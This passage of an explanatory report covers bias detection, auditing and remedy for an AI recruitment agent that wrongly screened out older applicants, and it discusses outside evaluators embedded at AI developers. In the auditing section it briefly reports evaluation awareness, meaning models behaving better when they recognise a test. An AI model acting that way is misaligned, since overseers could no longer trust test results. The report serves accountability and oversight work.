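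The OECD also wants companies to look for harms that earlier due diligence overlooked, and to assess whether their engagement with affected people was timely, accessible and safe. It suggests periodic assessments of business partners to confirm that a harm has stopped, so the staffing firm shouldn't rely on the harness provider's assurance that the new default works.

### How quickly the firm can see a gap

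The agent forwarded most applicants at a rate of 30% but older ones at only 21%. If the firm compares 500 decisions from each group, it can expect about 150 people forwarded from the first and 105 from the second. Some of any gap may be due to chance. The standard error measures this as the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. For this gap it is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 500), or about 0.027, so the gap of 0.09 is about 3.3 standard errors. If the agent treated both groups alike, a gap that large would appear about once in 1,000 comparisons.

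With only 100 decisions per group, the same gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the firm would have little reason to act on it.

The older group sends 40,000 applications a year, or about 110 a day, so it reaches 500 applications in under five days. By then the agent has wrongly screened out about 45 people, compared with 3,600 if the firm waits for a yearly review. Smaller gaps take much longer to reach the same 3.3 standard errors, as the table shows.

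| Forwarding rates | Decisions needed per group | Time for the older group to send them | People wrongly screened out by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 500 | Under 5 days | 45 |
| 30% and 27% | 4,900 | About 45 days | About 150 |
| 30% and 29% | 45,300 | Nearly 14 months | About 450 |

If 2,000 wheelchair users apply each year and face the nine-point gap, it takes three months to receive the 500 applications the firm needs to be confident of the gap. By then the agent has wrongly screened out about 45 people, as it would in a larger group, but they are a much larger share of this one.

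Checking every 500 applications means about 80 checks a year, so the firm has to decide how large a gap triggers an alarm. With a threshold of two standard errors, it would get three or four false alarms a year for each group it watches. With a threshold of three, it would get one every four or five years, but it would miss the real nine-point gap in the first batch of 500 about four times in ten. Comparing those 500 decisions with the roughly 2,000 that everyone else receives in the same period would make the gap about 4.3 standard errors. The firm would then detect it in the first batch about nine times in ten, even with the threshold at three.

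An alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may have applied for harder jobs that week. Harm can also occur without an alarm. American regulators use a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. The agent fails this test with rates of 21% and 30%. It would pass with rates of 27% and 30%, although 1,200 older applicants a year would still lose their chance.

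Comparing groups can't reveal a fault that affects everyone alike, such as an agent that misreads one file format. To find such faults, recruiters have to reread a random sample of rejections. Rereading 300 takes 40 hours at eight minutes each, and will very probably turn up at least one error if 1% of rejections are wrong. Criminal convictions wrongly attributed to applicants are too rare to find this way, so the firm will mostly learn of them from applicants.

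### The records this needs

For each decision, the firm needs the date, the outcome, the versions of the model and instructions, the text the model received and anything a reviewer changed. Without the versions, the firm could see that a gap between groups opened in March but not that a model update caused it. The harness provider has most of this in its logs, so the contract should require a weekly export. The firm can calculate weekly totals for each group from these records and keep them long after it deletes the applications.

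Age bias is easier to test for, because many applications reveal age and data protection law gives it no special protection. To use data on ethnicity or health, the firm has to meet the conditions in the AI Act's new rule on bias testing. An anonymous voluntary questionnaire may be simpler, but the firm can't link the answers to individual decisions, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

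Some companies estimate a person's group from a name or address, which makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. If the estimate puts one in five people in each sample into the wrong group, a nine-point gap shrinks to 5.4 points, or about two standard errors with 500 decisions per group. The company may well conclude that there is no real gap. Guessing someone's ethnicity also raises the legal problem the company was trying to avoid.

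### What factory auditors missed

Applicants have little reason to trust figures the firm collects about itself, so the firm may want an outsider to check them. But clothing brands have for decades used outside auditors to check factories, with poor results.

In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard for labour conditions and workplace safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but a safety inspection is meant to find locked exits regardless of how a fire starts.

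The Rana Plaza building collapsed the following April. Auditors had inspected at least two of its factories against buyers' codes of conduct. Buyers explained afterwards that those audits didn't cover the building's structure.

Studies of large numbers of audits have found similar failures. Sarosh Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) examined a global auditing company's records of tens of thousands of audits from 2011 to 2017. About 45% of the audits relied on false or unreliable information, such as invented wage records. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that almost 80% of the suppliers either stayed the same or got worse over time.

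### Why the audits failed

One reason auditors underreport violations is that they want to be hired again. Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries for *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had inspected the factory before, and when they had less training. The audits differed in many ways, so the study can't completely separate the effect of payment from other differences.

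An audit can work if the company being audited doesn't choose or pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team check some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited polluted less.

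Advance notice can also make an audit less reliable. A factory that knows when auditors are coming can unlock its exits, coach its workers and prepare a second set of wage records. An AI model may likewise behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing finished models. An auditor who runs the recruitment agent on obviously artificial CVs may therefore see better behaviour than it shows in real use. Real applications from the previous month are a better test.

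The third weakness is that auditors may not check what causes the harm. A building can collapse after passing an audit if nobody inspected its columns, and an auditor who asks only for the staffing firm's AI policy won't find a ten-year limit in another company's software. The certificate then does harm because managers stop looking for problems.

### Results under mandatory laws

The French and German due diligence laws are hard to judge by results because neither requires companies to publish comparable figures on harm. Two American laws offer better evidence, but their results differ.

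Since 2010, mining companies listed in the United States have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Including the records in financial reports seems to have made mines safer, even though the records were already public elsewhere.

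The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and in some cases to carry out due diligence on the source. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines.

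The mining companies had to publish a count of harm at sites they ran. Under the minerals rule, companies described their inquiries into distant suppliers, but a civil war has many causes that no phone maker controls. A staffing firm that reports on its own AI agent is much more like a mining company, because it runs the system that causes the harm and can count the results.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

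In 2026 two large model developers agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators can see the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions.

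Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them. A METR team started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and METR took no payment beyond free tokens (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

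These terms are a clear improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review of its August report, although it required no redactions.

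The new access has already led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Factory auditors seldom contradict a client in public. But readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

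OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a six-week pilot.

| | Typical factory audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
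|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | From the factory or its buyer | None, apart from free tokens | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | A few days on site | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Usually confidential | No veto, but redactions | No results on internal-only models, and redactions |
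| Telling readers about limits | Rare | Allowed | Allowed |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. It helps that the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

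Critics focus on the assessors' limited access to OpenAI's staff and records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The factory record supports the critics here, because workers who need a manager's permission to speak are unlikely to report hazards such as a locked door.

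Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

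### Who checks the deployer and the harness provider

All of these evaluators work at model developers and look for models that deceive people or escape control, so none of them would notice a staffing firm in another country rejecting older applicants. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness. Such an evaluator would have missed it in the recruitment case.

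The law provides limited outside checks. For recruitment systems, the EU AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an independent body, though authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits only for very large online platforms and search engines.

New York City has gone further with employers. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each decides for itself whether its tool is covered, which is a serious flaw in the law. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York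 State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The audits also compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, so even a perfect audit would have missed the 3,600.

Outsiders can also test a deployer without access to its logs and without asking or warning it. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. A union could test the recruitment agent the same way, using pairs of CVs that differ only in the date of the vocational certificate. Under the old settings, the agent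 would have rejected every CV whose only certificate was more than ten years old, so a few dozen pairs would have been enough to reveal the problem. However, the tester has to guess which detail matters, and the test wastes some of the recruiters' time.

For regular checks, the Gujarat design would suit the harness provider's clients. They could pay fixed fees into a pool, let a union draw the auditor at random from an agreed list, and have a second auditor repeat one in ten checks. Governments could also fund these audits. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments might support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding and independence. Auditors of companies that deploy agents need that support at least as much.

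*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence instead. Her argument is strong for that risk but much weaker for recruitment. Forwarding rates are easy to define, the statistical methods are a century old, and courts have argued over selection rates for decades. Auditors of hiring agents could start now, while researchers work out how to audit AI developers.

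### What a useful public report contains

The OECD says a company should publish the significant harms and risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did and by when, how it tracks the results, and any remedy it provided. For AI, the OECD adds the system's limitations and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. It also wants companies to tailor the information to different readers, so an applicant shouldn't have to search an annual report for it.

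Companies already answer questions of this kind under the OECD's reporting framework for advanced AI. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation names the measures it uses, such as the frequency of flagged outputs and differences in performance across demographic groups. Readers can see from this that the organisation is checking, but an applicant needs each measure's value, the number of people it is based on and the change since last year.

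The staffing firm could publish something like this: "Last year our agent forwarded 21% of older applicants and 30% of others. We estimate that it wrongly screened out 3,600 people. Two settings caused this. We changed both, and in the 12 weeks since, the rates have been 29% and 30%." It should add how long the fault lasted, how many people complained, who checked the figures and who paid that person. It should also say that it can't yet tell whether the remaining one-point gap is due to chance.

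Principle 21 allows a company to protect legitimate commercial confidentiality, and the OECD also mentions competition law and security. The firm can fairly withhold the price it pays, weaknesses that an attacker could use and perhaps the exact wording of its instructions to the agent, since applicants could write their CVs to match. It should also leave out forwarding rates for very small groups, because a figure based on four people may identify one of them, but it has no such reason to withhold the other forwarding rates.

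Supplier confidentiality is harder to deal with. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, so the firm should obtain the right to publish its own outcomes before it signs. Only the harness provider can compare the same default across 1.7 million applications. It could publish the combined figures without naming clients, but if it has few of them, a competitor might guess which one did badly.

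A company that withholds information can still say what kind is missing, why, and whether its conclusions depend on it. METR did this in its assessment of Anthropic, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The staffing firm could also give the full version to someone outside its control, such as the regulator or a union bound to confidentiality. Admitting to 3,600 wrongful rejections will probably lead to claims for compensation, but the people rejected have no other way of learning that they have a claim.

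## Providing remedy to people harmed

Correcting the certificate rule and the ten-year limit protects the staffing firm's future applicants but doesn't help the older people the agent has already rejected, most of whom still don't know why they heard nothing further.

### Who owes remedy, and in what form

Under Principle 22 of the UN Guiding Principles, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 22* reproduces, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide for remedy or cooperate in it "through legitimate processes". Here the staffing firm and the harness provider have that responsibility. The model developer is only linked to the harm, so it may help but doesn't have to. It would help most by keeping the retired model version available, so that the staffing firm can rerun old decisions on the model that made them.

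The OECD describes the goal of remedy as putting people, where possible, in the situation they would be in if the harm had never happened. It lists five forms of remedy, which a company can combine.

| Form | What it involves | For the rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restoring the person's position | A recruiter reads the application again and puts the person forward for similar jobs |
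| Compensation | Money for harm that someone can value | A payment for the lost chance of a job |
| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal or social help | Legal help to clear a false criminal match |
| Satisfaction | Acknowledgement, apology, sanctions | A letter that admits the discrimination |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes that prevent a repeat, including ending the system | Corrected settings and outside checks |

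Companies will be tempted to stop at the last row, since the firm had to correct its settings anyway. The Guiding Principles don't guard against this very well because, as a United Nations report on effective remedy points out, they set criteria for complaint procedures without explaining what an effective remedy is. A firm could answer every complaint promptly and politely and still leave each applicant no better off than when the rejection email arrived. The OECD's goal is a better test because it requires the firm to ask what each person still lacks.

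### A complaints channel people can use

Principle 29 calls on companies to set up or join a grievance mechanism that people can use directly, without going to court first. This lets a company repair harm early and reveals faults that its own checks have missed. According to the commentary in Shift's *Pillar 3*, a complaint needn't allege a human rights abuse. A person can simply dispute a fact, for example by saying "I do have the certificate."

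Principle 31 sets eight criteria for an effective mechanism. The last applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run.

| Criterion | Meaning | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | A union and an applicants' organisation help choose who decides disputed cases |
| Accessible | People know about it and can use it | A link and a phone number in every rejection email, open also to people who never applied |
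| Predictable | Known steps and time frames | A recruiter replies in five working days, and an outsider decides within 30 |
| Equitable | Fair access to information and advice | The applicant receives the file on the decision and free advice |
| Transparent | Progress reports and published results | Yearly figures on complaints, outcomes and delays |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes in line with human rights | No small payment in return for giving up the right to sue |
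| A source of learning | Patterns in complaints lead to changes | Three similar complaints trigger a rerun of old applications |
| Based on dialogue | Users help design it, and the parties seek agreement | The applicants' panel reviews it every year |

The commentary adds that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide. The commentary also lists fear of reprisal as a barrier to making a complaint. A rejected applicant may reasonably worry that a complaint will count against their next application, so the harness provider should store complaints where the screening agent can't read them.

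The workload of handling complaints is manageable. If 1% of the 143,600 people the agent rejects each year complain, and each complaint takes half an hour, the firm needs about 720 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

The best-known body of this kind in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) set up to review its decisions about posts. Meta funds the board through a trust and must carry out its rulings on individual posts. Between October 2020 and the end of 2021, users sent the board more than a million appeals. It published 20 decisions, 14 of which went against the company. That record shows some independence, but 20 decisions do little for the people behind the other million or so appeals. The board also can't award money, and its wider recommendations don't bind Meta.

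A small outside panel could still work for the staffing firm if the firm applied each ruling to everyone in the same position. If the panel found that the ten-year limit had treated one applicant unfairly, the firm would reopen every case in which the limit had removed a certificate, whether or not the applicant had complained.

### Learning that an agent acted

An applicant can't seek a remedy until she knows she has something to complain about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them. They can lose their claim through delay. German equality law generally gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation in writing, although courts have started this period later for people who couldn't have known of the discrimination.

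The deployer can state in the rejection email that an agent screened the application. If the deployer later finds a fault, it should write to everyone the fault may have affected and promise not to rely on any time limit that expired while they had no way of knowing about the fault. The harness provider can make its software label every message an agent sends as automated and add a reference number that leads to the log. Both features should be on by default.

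These measures fail when the agent never contacts the person it harms, such as a stranger whose conviction it wrongly attributed to an applicant. The background-check company can probably trace the stranger, so its contract with the firm should require it to tell people about confirmed mix-ups.

### Finding the company

Suppose the applicant answered an advertisement for a warehouse job. The rejection came from a no-reply address on the harness provider's domain, and the warehouse's owner has never heard of her. She could write to four companies, and each could truthfully answer that another is responsible. OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) describes remedy as an "ecosystem" that depends on many actors. Such an ecosystem helps the applicant only if those actors pass her complaint to one another.

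The deployer can agree with its suppliers that whichever company receives a complaint will forward it within two working days and tell the applicant who now has it. The harness provider can prevent its software from sending anything until the deployer has entered its legal name and a complaints address. The provider's support staff should also be able to identify the deployer from a reference number.

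Providing remedy is harder for a provider of general-purpose software, because its customers may be private individuals. If a woman receives threats from a stranger's agent, the provider shouldn't simply give her the customer's name, since anyone could then learn a customer's identity by pretending to be a victim. But it can stop the messages, preserve the logs and give the name to the police or a court.

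### Getting the records

The GDPR entitles an applicant to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. But the most useful records may be on the harness provider's servers, and the provider may delete them after six months. The relevant logs should therefore be preserved automatically when someone complains.

The provider can build one function that places this hold and another that exports a single person's file without other applicants' data. The file should contain the firm's record of the decision, including the CV as the model received it, and the requirement the agent applied. Without an export function, an engineer has to search the logs by hand for each of the roughly 1,400 complaints a year, and the firm will soon find reasons to refuse requests for files.

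An applicant who received her file would have seen a CV that stopped ten years ago, and could have explained the mistake without knowing anything about AI. Whoever decides disputed complaints also has to see the firm's full instructions to the agent, even if the firm keeps them secret from applicants.

### Proving the link

The rejected applicant cannot see the other 39,999 older people's results. EU equality law helps her somewhat, because once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none, but those facts are hard to obtain. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Meister* case that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

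The harness provider can make proof much easier by building a replay function, which reruns one application with one setting changed. A model may give different answers to the same question, so the function should run the application several times under each setting, perhaps 20. If the agent forwards the applicant twice in 20 runs with the ten-year limit and 15 times without it, the limit is very probably why she lost the place. The replay needs the same model version, so the developer's help matters.

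The deployer can also remove the need for individual proof by announcing that it will treat everyone who applied between two dates with a certificate more than ten years old as harmed, unless its own records show otherwise. This costs more, because some people whom a recruiter would also have rejected will receive something, but it is fairer than making thousands of people prove what only the company can check.

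### Finding someone able to pay

Lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, show how a claim can stall after the first four steps. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and other families later sued too. The company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the agreements, in four states, still needed final terms and court approval. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that further lawsuits over children's suicide and self-harm were still open in December.

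On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company, so families with unsettled claims must wait alongside its other creditors. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary claims for damages.

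The sale of Character.AI's business will probably not raise enough to pay everyone. The winning bidder for the platform offered over USD 32 million, including USD 24.7 million in cash, and Disney offered USD 20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash totals about USD 45 million, but the company had more than USD 50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was also losing USD 8 to 9 million a month in August, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), so the cash proceeds equal roughly five months of losses.

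The company's court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), proposed a sale "free and clear" of claims. The sale contract, signed on 16 November, required the court to find that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions before the sale closes (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). A reasonable argument for these terms is that a buyer who inherited the lawsuits would pay less or walk away, leaving the families a smaller sum to share. But the terms also let a new owner earn money from the same chatbots while the people they allegedly harmed wait for a share of the old owner's remaining assets. The court has scheduled its hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

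The January agreement also covered Character.AI's founders and Google, which had funded the company and licensed its technology, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* and Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). This was an advantage for the families in the settled cases, because a claimant who can also claim against a second, solvent company depends much less on what happens to the first.

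Under the terms of the sale, accounts and data of users under 18 won't pass to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but those accounts may also hold chats that a grieving family needs as evidence, so an independent party should preserve them until the lawsuits end.

The staffing firm's weak point is its 300-person harness provider. Before signing, the firm can ask for proof of insurance that would pay claims against the provider. The provider can put a small part of each fee into a trust that its other creditors can't reach. The firm should also agree to pay applicants itself and recover the provider's share afterwards, so that the firm bears the loss rather than the applicants if the provider goes bankrupt.

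### What to do for the 31,600

The agent rejected 31,600 of the 40,000 older applicants. About 3,600 of them should have gone forward, and about 180 of those would have been hired. The other 28,000 would have been rejected anyway.

The firm has a rough list of the people affected, because it reran the applications with both settings off and the agent forwarded 3,600 more people. But the same model might choose differently among borderline CVs on another run, so nobody can say for certain who the 3,600 are. Nobody can identify the 180 at all, because no rerun can show whom a client would have hired.

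Suppose that not getting the job cost each of the 180 older applicants EUR 10,000 in earnings before they found other work. Their total loss is then EUR 1.8 million. Using the agent saved the firm the cost of about six recruiters, or EUR 300,000 a year, so on these assumptions the applicants lost six times what the firm saved in a year.

| | Re-screen everyone | Pay everyone | Change the system only |
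|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the companies | 4,200 hours at eight minutes each, about EUR 130,000 | EUR 1.8 million | Almost nothing more |
| The 180 who would have got a job | A new chance, after most of the jobs have gone | EUR 57 for a loss of EUR 10,000 | Nothing |
| The other 3,420 who should have gone forward | A new chance | EUR 57 | Nothing |
| The 28,000 others | A reading by a person | EUR 57 | Nothing |

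Re-screening rejected applicants is the only option that could still lead to a job, but recruiters would miss some of those wrongly rejected, and the vacancies have changed. If the number of jobs is fixed, each job that goes to a wrongly rejected person is one that a current applicant, who has done nothing wrong, does not get. The firm should therefore put wrongly rejected people forward on equal terms with new applicants, not ahead of them.

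If a firm pays everyone, no one has to prove anything, but each payment is so small that it seems insulting. A firm that only changes the system does not meet its duty under Principle 22, however good the change is.

A combination works better. The firm writes to all 31,600, explains the fault and apologises. Recruiters reread the 3,600 applications on the list and those of anyone else who asks. Everyone on the list, including anyone a recruiter adds, receives EUR 500, the value of a 1-in-20 chance of gaining EUR 10,000. Courts have compensated people for lost chances before. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of GBP 100 to an actress who missed the final interview in a contest because her invitation came late. She had been one of 50 finalists for 12 theatre engagements, and nobody could say whether she would have won.

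If one in ten of the other 28,000 asks for a review, and one in ten of those succeeds, the firm pays a further EUR 140,000. With the recruiters' time, the whole remedy costs just under EUR 2 million. EUR 500 is too little for the 180 and too much for everyone else on the list, which is unavoidable when nobody can tell them apart. The firm should agree the amount with a union or applicants' organisation.

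The firm's lawyers may reasonably object that the letter will invite lawsuits. EU law allows discrimination claims from people who would not have got the job anyway, although in *Draehmpaehl* (1997) the Court of Justice accepted that a country may cap their compensation at three months' salary. At a salary of EUR 2,500 a month, 1,000 successful claims at that cap would cost EUR 7.5 million. That potential bill explains why companies stay silent, but the right to claim also shows that the discrimination harmed the 28,000 too, since they went through an unfair process. The firm can fairly deduct the EUR 500 from a later court award, but it shouldn't make people give up their right to sue in order to receive the EUR 500.

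### Dividing the bill

The two companies can start from the rerun, which traced 800 of the 3,600 to the certificate rule, 400 to the ten-year default and 2,400 to the two together. If each company takes responsibility for the people its own setting excluded and half of the joint group, the firm is responsible for 2,000 people (56%) and the provider for 1,600 (44%).

The firm should pay more than this, around two thirds. It decided what counted against an applicant, had the outcomes, and could have compared age groups at any time. The provider should pay a third, because it sold the software for recruitment and could have tested the default on long CVs before releasing it. On a bill of just under EUR 2 million, the firm would pay about EUR 1.3 million and the provider about EUR 650,000.

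Some facts would change how the firm and the provider split the payment. If the provider had clearly warned clients that the default drops old qualifications, the firm should pay nearly everything. If another client had already complained about missing certificates, the provider's share should rise to half or more. The contract can name an expert to decide the split within 60 days, as long as applicants get their money first.

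If the provider's other clients have similar rules, its one-third share would grow to about EUR 5.5 million across all 1.7 million applications, which could bankrupt a 300-person company.

### If the company refuses

People who cannot get a remedy from a company can seek one through the state, but a report to the UN Human Rights Council describes remedies under domestic law as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and more so in cross-border cases.

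After Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent incitement in Myanmar, Rohingya refugee groups asked it to fund a USD 1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. According to Amnesty International, Facebook declined in early 2021, saying it didn't directly engage in philanthropy. It thus treated a claim for remedy as a request for charity. In December 2021 refugees sued the company in California for at least USD 150 billion, and lawyers in London announced a parallel claim. The company argued that the refugees had sued too late and that an American statute, Section 230, protected it from liability for what users post. A federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether Facebook had contributed to the violence.

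The sum they first asked for was tiny compared with the company's revenue. The company had already admitted its failings, so it could have started with the schools and argued about the rest later.

Young refugees also complained to a National Contact Point. Every government that has committed to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run one of these offices, which hear complaints about companies and offer mediation. The complaint reached the American office, which was considering it in 2022. Complaining is free and doesn't require proof that a company broke the law, but a contact point can't order a company to do anything or award damages.

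Two other technology cases show that a contact point may help people in later cases more than those who complain. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. Two years later, the office found that Gamma had fallen short on human rights policy and due diligence, but it couldn't establish whether the company had supplied Bahrain. In 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained on behalf of 474 Myanmar groups about Telenor's sale of its mobile network in Myanmar. The groups feared the sale would expose customers' data to the military. The Norwegian contact point brought the two sides together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in October 2022, seven months after the sale had gone through.

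The amended CSDDD will add a stronger route to remedy against the staffing firm, but not against the harness provider, which is too small. Under Article 12, a company that caused or jointly caused a harm must provide remedy. If only a business partner caused it, the company may choose to provide remedy. "Jointly caused" is narrower than the UN's "contributed", and companies will probably argue over the difference. Article 14 requires a complaints procedure open to affected people, unions and some campaign groups. People who complain can ask for follow-up, reasons for the decision and, where the harm is severe, a meeting with company representatives.

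People who are harmed don't have to use the procedure before suing. But whether they can win compensation depends on national law, because the 2026 amendments removed the EU-wide liability rule. A supervisory authority can still order a company to provide remedy, which may be more useful to 3,600 people than suing separately.

*Remedy for human rights violations in global supply chains* (Trusgnach and Martin-Ortega, 2022) reports that most people harmed in supply chains get no remedy. It attributes this partly to companies designing remedies through audits and corrective plans without involving the people harmed. The same could easily happen with AI agents if the deploying company and the agent's provider settle a dispute between themselves and the applicants harmed never learn about it.

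### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its agent causes even if it took reasonable care. EU discrimination law already comes close to this for employers, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination doesn't depend on fault. Strict liability for agents would therefore make the most difference to harness providers and model developers, and for harms other than discrimination, such as when an agent emails a tenant's manager about overdue rent.

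The main argument for strict liability is that the company chose to use an agent and gains from it, while the person harmed usually had no say. Under a fault-based rule, the victim bears the loss if all the companies show that they took reasonable care. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that a court would not think to ask about. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 for applying it to the most advanced AI systems, with punitive damages for companies that risk disasters too large to insure.

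Strict liability does not make it easier to prove that an agent caused the harm, however. An applicant who can't show that the agent caused her rejection will lose under either rule. Strict liability could also distort firms' choices, because a firm that had to pay for every mistake by an agent but only for careless mistakes by recruiters might keep the recruiters even if they made more mistakes. If every mistaken rejection gave rise to a claim, a screening agent would be unaffordable, though employers have never had to compensate people for honest misjudgements. A sensible rule would instead cover discrimination, false information about a person, exposure of private data and physical or psychological injury.

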